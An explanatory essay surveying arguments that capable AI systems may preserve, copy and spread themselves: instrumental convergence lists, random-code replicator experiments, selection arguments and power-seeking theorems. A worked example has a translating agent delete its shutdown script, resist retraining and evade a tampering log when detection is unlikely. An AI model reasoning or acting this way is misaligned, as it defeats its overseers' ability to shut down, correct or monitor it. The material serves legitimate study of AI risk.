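# Self-preservation, self-replication and self-sufficiency in intelligent systems, and what they mean for AI risk

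## Which activities have been attributed to intelligent systems?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have expected very capable machines to engage in five activities: self-preservation, self-replication, spreading, self-sufficiency and the creation of better intelligence. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) notes that self-improvement was already among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field. Several authors have since listed what an advanced system would do besides its assigned task, and much of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe starts from those lists.

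Most of today's leading AI systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep them on their own servers. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. A language model that answers one question and stops hardly qualifies as an agent, but the same model does if it has a web browser, a command line and a bug to fix, and chooses each step based on the last one.

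### The five activities

Self-preservation means acting to prevent one's own shutdown, deletion, replacement or alteration. A hare does it by running from a fox. Malicious software does it by disabling the antivirus program on the computer it has infected. An AI agent would do it by deleting a script it found that was due to switch it off.

Self-replication is the production of a separate working copy of oneself. In summer, many female aphids give birth without mating, and their daughters are genetic copies of them. Programs that copy themselves go back to the beginnings of computing. In *Self-Replication*, an overview of the research, Sipper traces one of its main tools, the cellular automaton, to the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. They conceived this grid of cells that change state by fixed rules in the 1940s to study how a pattern could reproduce itself. For an AI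 model, a working copy has to include the weights and the software that runs them. An agent has therefore replicated if it installs its weights on a second server and starts them up, but not if it only sends its notes there.

Spreading is repeated replication onto new machines or into new places, so that the number of copies grows. Rabbits spread across Australia in the nineteenth century from a small release on one estate. A computer worm spreads through a network when each infected machine infects others. An AI agent would spread by breaking into one server after another and leaving a running copy on each.

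Self-sufficiency, which means staying in operation and replacing what wears out without human work, is harder to find outside biology. A wolf feeds itself and its wounds heal. The software in a solar-powered weather station can run unattended for months, but a technician eventually has to change the battery. An AI agent that earned money online and rented its own servers would be partly self-sufficient, though people would still run the power station and replace failed disks. A system can also replicate without being self-sufficient. According to Scientific American, simulated replicators appeal to researchers because they remove the need to worry about energy and physical construction. A self-sufficient machine would have to handle both.

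The last activity, creating better intelligence, means producing a more capable successor, which an AI might design, train or turn itself into. Humans are the only animals that set out to build something more intelligent than themselves. Meerkats teach their pups to handle scorpions, but this only brings the pups up to the level of the adults. A chess engine that trains by playing against itself becomes stronger than the version that began training. An AI agent creates a successor when it writes and runs the training code for a model more capable than the one it runs on.

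### Goals, abilities and tendencies

Most of the lists explain these activities in terms of goals. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. For a student who wants to become a doctor, passing chemistry is usually an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation.

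A machine does not need feelings to do any of this. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2026) treats an AI's "goals", "fears" and "beliefs" as harmless metaphors, because a system able to carry out complex plans towards an objective will act as if it had them.

Researchers who test AI systems also distinguish between what a system can do when told to (capability) and what it tends to do unasked (propensity). Whether the act would serve the system's goals is a separate question. For example, a locksmith can open a stranger's front door and might profit from doing so, but almost never does it.

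### The lists, from 1965 onwards

The first activity is designing better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, including its conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

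This list has one entry, which follows from the definition and concerns what the machine could do. Good (1962) had already questioned whether a machine would want to do it, remarking that a "selfish" machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. To avoid this problem, he proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote the first substantial lists. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked what else systems that improve themselves would do, and arrived at four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He treated replication as something the self-preservation drive promotes rather than as a separate drive, and rapid physical expansion as an effect of the drive for resources.

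The better-known version is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which came out in a conference volume in 2008. Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit and act as rational economic agents. He also expected them to protect their utility function, the formula that scores how desirable each outcome is, and the mechanism that measures utility. Finally, he argued that they will tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Writers count these drives differently. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, counted six.

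Omohundro's running example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess, includes copying, which that inventory omits. In the talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that without careful design the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to steal resources.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the drives into a general thesis and gave it the name instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. His own list has five entries:

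- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals
- cognitive enhancement
- technological perfection
- resource acquisition

Bostrom attached conditions to these that later summaries tend to drop. The reason for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Cognitive enhancement is useful only where it helps the agent achieve its goal, and an agent may prefer less of it if it has reliable expert advice or if thinking uses a lot of resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

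Bostrom discusses replication under technology and resources rather than as a separate item among his five instrumental goals. His example is the von Neumann probe, an automatic spaceship that repairs and copies itself and could extend a superintelligence's reach beyond the Solar System. One successful probe would be enough to start colonising a large part of the observable universe, so the extra resources would take very little effort to obtain. Bostrom also pointed out that easy copying weakens one kind of self-preservation. Where software can duplicate itself exactly, the survival of any particular copy may matter little compared with the survival of the goal.

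Omohundro returned to the subject the following year, and his lists from that time differ slightly. The abstract of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) gives the universal drives as self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post drawn partly from the same article, also has four groups, but it adds self-improvement and puts replication under self-protection, since a system with copies in many locations loses less when one copy is destroyed. His view had probably not changed between the two. The headings are a matter of convenience, and it should matter little whether an activity has its own heading or falls under another.

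*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argued that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to make copies of itself if copies mean more chess. Omohundro added that the same logic holds for anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but considered them irrelevant to most real systems.

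Shorter lists also appeared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, named five motivations in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*: to self-improve, to be optimally rational, to retain the original goals, to acquire resources and to protect itself. MIRI's list omits copying, but Waser, a critic of Omohundro's gloomier conclusions, included both reproduction and community in his list of subgoals, which he took to be the source of human values. In a more recent list, on the *Instrumental Convergence* page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a superintelligence survives, pushes its technology to the physical limit, claims the stars as resources and improves its own software.

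The longest list is *Convergent instrumental strategies*, from Arbital, a mid-2010s online encyclopedia that covered AI safety in detail. It describes an AI that, through some obscure error, has the goal of filling the universe with a tiny paperclip-shaped pattern, and it lists strategies that would help. The AI could avoid shutdown, for example by running a copy elsewhere while its programmers believe the system is off. It could create future superintelligences through a continuous line of successors. It could also build self-replicating interstellar probes, with error-correcting codes to keep copying mistakes from changing their goals, and spread as fast as possible to distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Arbital labels these strategies "plausibly/probably convergent" and gives a second, shorter list of strategies it rates as implausible, such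 as keeping humans around because they might someday contribute to paperclip science.

### How far the lists agree

In the table, "named" marks an activity that has its own entry, and "within" marks one that appears only as part or an effect of another entry. The 2013 row combines Omohundro's abstract with his post.

| List | Self-preservation | Self-replication | Spreading | Self-sufficiency | Better intelligence |
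|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | no | no | no | no | named |
| Omohundro, 2007 | named | within | within (physical expansion) | no | assumed from the start |
| Omohundro, 2008 | named | in the chess example | in the chess example | no | named |
| Bostrom, 2012 | named | within (probes) | within (colonisation) | hinted at (self-mending probes) | named |
| Omohundro, 2013 | named | named | within (dispersed copies) | no | named |
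| Omohundro, 2016 | named | named | no | no | named |
| MIRI, undated | named | no | no | no | named |
| Arbital, mid-2010s | named | named | named | implied (factories, power) | named |

No standard list contains all five activities. Self-preservation and the creation of better intelligence appear in almost all of them. Replication appears in only some, sometimes as an aim but more often as a means of surviving or reaching distant resources. Arbital's list comes closest to including all five, but it covers self-sufficiency only through separate entries on manufacturing and power production.

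The gap is a little surprising, because a system that needs people to keep its power on has a strong reason to keep those people alive and working. It may be partly explained by confusion with resource acquisition, which nearly every list includes. The two are different, since a system could hold a great deal of money and computing power and still stop within weeks if electricians stopped working. The lists also contain entries outside the five, chiefly resource acquisition and efficiency. Goal-content integrity, which Bostrom kept separate, belongs under self-preservation as defined above, since that covers resistance to alteration. Governments and AI companies also keep lists, but these cover dangerous capabilities to test for, not what an intelligent system would pursue.

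### Three claims a list can make

Hardly anyone has claimed that the listed activities are part of what intelligence is. Good came nearest, because his definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. The other authors define intelligence by success at reaching goals. Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. MIRI uses the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. None of these three definitions includes survival or copying, so a machine that planned superbly could meet them all and still let anyone switch it off.

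A weaker claim is that intelligence makes the activity possible, as in Good's argument about machine design. Some claims look similar but rest on a property other than intelligence. *Why We Need Friendly AI* observes that human-level AIs could be copied across whatever hardware was available until they outnumbered people. This is possible because an AI is software, and unintelligent software such as a spreadsheet can be copied in the same way. The article also makes a different sort of claim, predicting that advanced AIs will try to stay in existence, gather resources and improve themselves because doing so helps with almost any goal.

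Omohundro, Bostrom and Arbital all rely on the claim that pursuing a goal makes these activities useful. The claim concerns only whether the activities would serve the goal, so it can be true of a system that is unable to perform them, or of one that is able to but never does. Omohundro's wording hides the second possibility, because he uses "drive" to mean a tendency. Bostrom links usefulness to behaviour by adding the premise that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its instrumental reasons and act on them.

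Human beings are a difficult case for that premise, and *AI prediction case study 5* uses them to test Omohundro's argument. People are intelligent and have goals, but they do not maximise expected utility as the theory describes. They seldom try to become more rational, and some go out of their way not to. The paper concludes that Omohundro's prediction needs more assumptions than he gave it. Bostrom's conditions partly explain the human case, since a person who would gain little from better reasoning, or who can ask an expert, has little reason to work at it. But if the usefulness of self-improvement depends so heavily on an agent's circumstances, a list of activities is not enough to predict what a particular AI system will do, and Salib can dispute that AI would want to improve itself without denying that it could.

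## Do these activities belong to intelligence or to life?

If staying alive and making copies were part of intelligence, nobody could build a highly intelligent machine that lacked them. The definitions that Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI use leave both out. Shane Legg's definition, which MIRI uses, requires only success at reaching goals in many environments. Common descriptions of human intelligence also leave them out. *Intelligence*, a review of ways to measure it (Herzog and Herzog, 2025), lists reasoning, problem solving, planning, abstract thinking, the understanding of complex ideas and learning from experience. It describes general intelligence, the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests, as "the ability to solve various tasks and adapt actively to changing environments". Adaptation comes closest to survival, because an animal that adapts to a drought stays alive,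 but a translator also adapts when she picks up a new dialect, even though her life doesn't depend on it.

The definitions of intelligence and life may be unreliable. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram doubts that a general definition of intelligence is possible. He considers learning, adaptation and the handling of abstractions, and finds each of them in systems that nobody would call intelligent. For example, a fluid that carves a lasting pattern into a solid surface in a sense has a memory. Wolfram guesses that any workable definition will have to depend on details of human intelligence, and he sees the same difficulty with definitions of life. If we added the wish to survive to such a definition of intelligence because humans have it, we would learn only that a machine without the wish is unlike a human.

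Actual cases are better evidence that intelligence and replication can occur separately. A virus has no nervous system with which to reason or learn, yet it copies itself extremely well once it has entered a cell whose machinery it can use. A mule can learn a route and work out how to open a gate, but mules are almost always sterile. Mules do look after themselves, but a chess program shows that intelligence can also occur without self-preservation. It defends its king with superhuman skill but does nothing to stop the user from closing it.

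### Self-copying programs from random code

Experiments with random code suggest that copying needs neither a designer nor a long evolutionary history like that of viruses. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. They used a ten-instruction variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. The instructions move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and run loops. Nearly all of a byte's 256 possible values do nothing, so most of a typical random program has no effect.

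In each round the computer picks random pairs of programs, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as a single program for a limited number of steps, and cuts it in two again. Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers set no goal and gave no reward for copying. But if a program happens to write its own code over its partner, there are then two copies, and each can overwrite a new partner. One of the self-copiers that arose is little more than a loop in which one pointer moves right, reading, while the other moves left, writing. This reverses the code, which would ruin most programs, but this one is a palindrome, so the reversed copy is identical to the original.

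The team ran the soup 1,000 times, and self-copiers took over in 40 per cent of the runs within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes. Lucky starting strings explain few of these takeovers, because only three occurred in another 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds. Random mutations were not necessary either, as about half the runs without them, and with a fixed schedule of pairings, ended in a takeover.

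Self-copiers also arose in a version of the language Forth and in an emulation of the Z80, a real 8-bit microprocessor. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. Self-copiers that the team wrote by hand in SUBLEQ often took over the soup, so the language does permit copying. But the shortest was 60 bytes long, and chance may rarely produce a working self-copier of that length. A modified SUBLEQ allowed a 25-byte self-copier, but that soup also stayed random.

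Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Later work from the same Google team undermines that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs each program through several chains of five copies and counts how many bytes stay the same. This let them find when the first self-copier appeared, which may be well before self-copiers take over the soup, and compare the soup with plain random search.

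| Where the programs came from | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| The soup, with programs running in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, plus a byte value that helps to align the two pointers | 94,000 |

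Random search with a sensible mix of bytes was far better at finding self-copiers than the soup of interacting programs. But self-copiers need interaction to spread, because a program can't replace another without interacting with it. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build new code from previously copied pieces, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

However the replicators arise, their copying involves no intelligence. The loop reads a byte, writes a byte and moves on. The experiments therefore have little bearing on whether a large language model would copy itself. To do so, the model would have to move many gigabytes of weights to a computer able to run them, which will not happen by chance.

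### Self-maintenance as the root of cognition

Some biologists and philosophers have long argued that all cognition grows out of an organism's effort to keep itself going. Their central concept is autopoiesis, literally "self-production", a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined in the 1970s. An autopoietic system continually makes its own parts. A cell's chemical reactions, for instance, build the membrane that holds them together, and the cell falls apart if they stop.

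Because a cell can fail in this way, some things are good for it and others bad. Sugar feeds a bacterium and acid threatens it, but neither is good or bad for a pebble. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is therefore responding to what matters for it, and on this view the problem solving of mules and humans is a far more elaborate version of the same thing. Nothing is good or bad for a chess program. Winning matters to the people who run it, so they are solving a problem and using the program as a tool.

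This answers the chess example, and the mule and the virus were never a problem for an account based on self-maintenance. It can count a mule as a cognitive being, because a mule maintains itself although it cannot reproduce, and exclude a virus particle, which reproduces but does not maintain itself. But even if the account is correct, it ties intelligence only to self-preservation and perhaps to self-sufficiency. It gives no reason to expect intelligent systems to replicate, spread or build successors.

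Herzog and Herzog (2025), in *Superintelligence*, call natural intelligence autopoietic and existing AI a tool, and they see no Darwinian danger from AI until it becomes autonomous and self-serving on a sufficient scale. Some researchers want to make artificial systems more like organisms. *Generative models of living development* proposes giving them bodies and internal variables that they have to regulate and whose disturbance affects the rest of the system. A robot of this kind might have to keep its charge and temperature within limits or gradually lose its memory and movement. It would then have something at stake, and its engineers would have deliberately given it a form of self-preservation.

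Part of the dispute is over the word "cognition". Reserving the word for beings with something to lose doesn't change how well the chess program plays, and arguments about AI risk concern what a system does. Neither side predicts that a program with no body and nothing at stake will resist shutdown merely because it is intelligent. They disagree about whether such a program could become very intelligent in the first place, and each new ability that AI acquires without a body makes it harder to argue that it couldn't.

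Freestone goes further in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that survival comes before every other goal because anything that doesn't persist can't achieve much. On this view, an AI that manages someone's calendar must first keep itself going, and in the long run it will manage the calendar only if doing so helps it persist. Omohundro and Bostrom hold the reverse, treating survival as a means to other goals.

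Freestone admits that his premise is a tautology. It is also too weak to support his conclusion, because a thing can persist through somebody else's efforts. Calendar software persists because customers pay for it and engineers maintain it. A commenter on the post also pointed out that many people want sex without offspring, so an evolved creature can pursue something other than reproduction. Freestone replied that if enough people did this, humans would start to disappear. That may be true, but it is a prediction about a population over many generations and doesn't settle what any individual will want.

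### Where survival drives come from

Humans fear death because, among their ancestors, those who were careless about it left fewer descendants. A machine with a different history need not share this fear. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued similarly in 2019 that even if AI surpasses human intelligence in every respect, there is no reason to suppose it will develop human-like drives for dominance and selfishness, because AI is not a product of natural selection.

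In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess computers as evidence against the idea that a survival drive comes automatically with ability. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they have become no harder to control. But chess is an easy test because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, so it could not recognise a threat to itself however well it played.

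Under this argument, a machine could still acquire survival behaviour in two ways. It might infer that staying in operation serves some other goal, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence. Or selection might act on machines as it has on animals.

Selection needs no goals. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants survive and reproduce more than others. Suppose a computer has room for 1,000 programs, and 10 of them belong to a variant that leaves 11 copies per round where the others leave 10. After each round the computer deletes programs at random until 1,000 remain. The ratio of variant to ordinary programs starts at 1 to 99 and grows on average by a factor of 1.1 per round, so after n rounds the variant's share is roughly

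1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 99)

The variant's share is 2.6 per cent after 10 rounds and 10 per cent after 25. It reaches a majority of 52 per cent in round 49 and passes 99 per cent in round 97. With an advantage of only 1 per cent, it would still gain a majority, but not until round 462. But luck matters while a variant is rare. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a single hand-written self-copier into a random soup, a takeover followed within 128 rounds only 22 per cent of the time.

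The calculation is the same whatever the variant's advantage is, such as copying itself faster or being harder to delete. In the second case, the population would gradually fill with programs that avoid deletion, even though none of them wants anything.

In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) watched survival behaviour develop in small neural networks placed in simple games with no score to maximise. A network vanished when it met the game's condition for death. Until then, it had some chance at every step of leaving a slightly mutated copy in an empty neighbouring cell. In one game, a network had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. After roughly 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its copies soon filled every cell.

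In other games, the networks learned not to win. The end of a game of Space Invaders counted as death, so the successful networks shot every alien except one and then dodged its fire. In Pong, where losing a point counted as death, they found a spot from which the computer opponent returned the ball to the same place forever. The researchers had built in the copying and decided what counted as death, so the networks did not invent reproduction. But selection alone was enough to make them prolong their existence at the expense of the games' intended purpose.

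### Does selection favour self-preserving AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that Lewontin's conditions for natural selection will hold for AI. He expects there to be many AI agents, which will differ because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to their own needs. New versions will resemble old ones because developers modify existing models and reuse their designs and training data. The conditions require only some resemblance, not exact copies. Some agents will spread more than others because people adopt or imitate them more often.

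Hendrycks illustrates self-preservation with two AIs. One is easy to deactivate, and the other is so involved in a company's daily operations that removing it would be a serious nuisance. The first is much more likely to disappear. An agent might create such dependence deliberately, for instance by persuading its operators that an easy off-switch makes it unreliable, but the argument holds even if it doesn't. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He compares this to male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males and so leave more offspring.

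He expects competition to push in the same direction. A company whose AI must never break the law may lose business to one whose AI only has to avoid getting caught. A human generation takes decades, but software could pass through many generations in minutes, so even a small advantage like the one in the calculation above could spread very quickly.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people often killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. The usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction, and by that test AI is thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition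 of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI development also departs from ordinary evolution in other ways. Engineers make large, planned changes, whereas evolution mostly takes small steps. Improvements also pass freely between unrelated systems, which blurs the lines of descent. They acknowledge that none of this makes domesticated AI safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could likewise select AI for its ability to kill.

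The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with domestic animals too comforting. In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", which Boudry quotes at length, they point out that farmers select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect how easily people can control the animal, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which narrows the gap that lets humans stay in control. They add that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers the first point with his example of chess computers. To the second he replies that thousands of separate farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and breeds without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to end up with one type of AI.

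Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI systems have to judge them by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Hendrycks describes a similar weakness in training based on human ratings, which rewards answers that people believe are right, including some that are wrong. If people select AI systems by how they appear, a system that only seems docile may do as well as one that is docile.

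Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI which hides its selfishness to pass a test must already be selfish, so the deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. That is a fair answer to stories about scheming machines, but not to Hendrycks's example of an AI that is inconvenient to remove, which involves no deception. A firm keeps the system because replacing it would stop the business for a week, other firms do the same, and after some years the systems in use are disproportionately the ones that are hard to switch off. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for breeders changing a stock without meaning to, and it seems to fit this case better than either blind evolution or deliberate domestication. The strength of the effect is unknown. Customers also like products they can easily replace, and a developer who noticed the trend could select against it.

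Both camps think it would be a grave danger if people lost control of AI reproduction altogether. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. If copies varied and made further copies without supervision, they could come under blind selection. Boudry does not think the world is close to this. Müller and colleagues do, partly because AI models have already copied themselves in tests, and they want regulators to act before the risk is obvious. Feral AI would be difficult to get rid of because a clean-up that deleted 99 per cent of the copies would leave the ones best at escaping it. The next generation would descend from those, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

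## Why would a system with another goal protect itself?

A system with a goal may protect itself because it works out that being shut down would get in the way of that goal, even if its designers never gave it a wish to survive. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's short version, quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This argument, called instrumental convergence, concerns a single system with a goal, whereas selection can fill a computer with programs that are hard to delete even if none of them has a goal.

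The argument has four premises:

- The system has a goal whose success depends on the future.
- Success is more likely if the system keeps running.
- The system can work this out.
- Resisting shutdown costs less, by the standards of the goal, than it gains.

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way to the kitchen. But a simple robot doesn't represent the fact that it has an off switch, so it will do nothing to stop anyone from using it. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, stresses that the argument implies only that a capable system may have a reason to stay on when that helps with its task, not that every AI system will protect itself.

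### When resisting pays

Let V_on be how well the goal turns out, on average, if the system keeps running, and V_off how well it turns out after a shutdown. An agent that complies gets V_off. If it resists, it succeeds with probability p and gets V_on, and otherwise it gets V_off anyway. Resisting also has a cost, C, and an expected penalty, which is the probability q that people catch the agent multiplied by the loss L that follows. Resisting therefore pays only if

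p(V_on − V_off) > C + qL

All of these quantities are in units of the agent's own goal. Even strong disapproval of sabotage from its operators affects the calculation only if the agent's goal gives that disapproval weight or if the operators can do something about the sabotage.

Suppose an agent is translating an archive of 1,000 pages, and its goal is to have as many pages translated as possible. It has finished 400 when it finds a script that will shut it down tonight, and nobody else will translate the rest. V_on is 1,000 and V_off is 400. The agent could try to delete the script, with a 50 per cent chance of success. The attempt would take as long as translating 20 pages, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the operators would find out and throw away the 400 finished pages. The left side of the inequality is 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = 300 pages and the right side is 20 + 0.1 × 400 = 60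 pages, so resisting serves the agent's goal much better than accepting the shutdown.

If the operators install a log that exposes tampering nine times out of ten, the expected penalty rises to 360 pages and the right side to 380. The agent then does better to let the script run, even though its goal and intelligence haven't changed.

But a more capable agent might evade the log. If its chance of success were 90 per cent and its chance of discovery 30 per cent, the left side would be 540 and the right side 140, so the agent would again do better by resisting. An agent that complies only because of the penalty is safe only while its operators can catch resistance often enough to deter it.

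### Protecting the goal instead of the machine

The same reasoning applies to changes in the goal. Suppose the operators leave the translator running but plan to retrain it to write summaries. The other 600 pages would stay untranslated, so judged by its current goal, retraining is as bad as shutdown. The retrained system might pursue summaries just as single-mindedly, but the agent chooses before the retraining, based on the goal it has then.

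An agent can serve its goal without preserving itself when something else will carry on the work. Suppose the operators are shutting the translator down to make way for a newer program, which will finish all but 30 of the pages. V_off is now 970, and even without the log, resisting gains only 0.5 × 30 = 15 pages and loses 60, so the agent has no reason to resist. If the newer program would also translate some pages that the old one couldn't, V_off would exceed V_on and the agent would have a reason to help with its own replacement.

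This depends on how much the agent trusts its successor. If the agent thought there was a 50% chance that the operators would use the newer program for something else, V_off would be 685, halfway between 970 and 400. Resisting would then gain about 158 pages, so the agent would again delete the script.

This is why Bostrom ranks the survival of the goal above that of any one copy. He adds that advanced programs might swap memories and skills so freely that it would make more sense to identify them by their final goals than by their hardware or personality. He also describes situations in which an agent would deliberately change its goals. An agent that others don't trust to keep a bargain could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let them inspect the change. An agent might also delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and will almost certainly never matter.

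Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Their reason is that once an agent has dropped a goal, it is no longer failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right about an agent whose goals drift. A translator that loses interest in translation overnight has made no mistake about means and ends. The argument is less reassuring about an agent that learns today that it is due to be retrained tomorrow, because it still has the goal today and can act on it.

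### Theorems about resources and options

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, and several researchers have since tried to prove parts of their case mathematically. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe divided into regions. The agent cares about the final state of only some regions, but it can use resources from one region to act in another.

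In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can permanently destroy a bit by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about only one region, which consists of four 0s. If that is the only region, the agent can burn two of the bits and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If there is a second region of four bits, it can burn all of those and flip all four of its own, for a score of 4. Every optimal strategy therefore burns the whole second region. The agent would still do this if it valued leaving that region untouched at 1 point, because burning it gains 2 points, but it would leave the region alone if it valued that at 3 points.

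The general theorem concerns what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that returns the resources it uses and produces extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually produce more energy than was used to make them. If the extra resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy involves taking them, unless the agent cares enough about the region to forgo the gain.

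The proof assumes an agent that always finds the best possible strategy. It also concerns acquiring resources and shows little about survival. The agent in the model stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing in that universe can destroy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they could represent its death only crudely, for instance with a rule that removes all its useful actions when certain regions enter certain states.

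*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals with shutdown directly. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. The paper analyzes what would be optimal for most reward functions, rather than for one in particular.

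A smaller version of their main example has only three places where the agent can end up. At the start, it can shut down, which puts it permanently in a state called Off, or it can enter a room. Inside the room it can stay forever at either A or B. Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and that Off, A and B carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possible orders:

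| Reward for Off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

Entering the room is best in four of the six cases. None of the reward functions includes survival, and entering is best more often only because the room contains more places to end up. If the room had 99 places instead of two, shutdown would be best in one case in a hundred.

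Turner and colleagues studied what happens when the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among states. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. They apply this to Pac-Man, where a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

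They also defined the power of a state, as the average over many reward functions of how well an agent could do from there:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A position in the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent that avoids shutdown is therefore seeking power in this sense.

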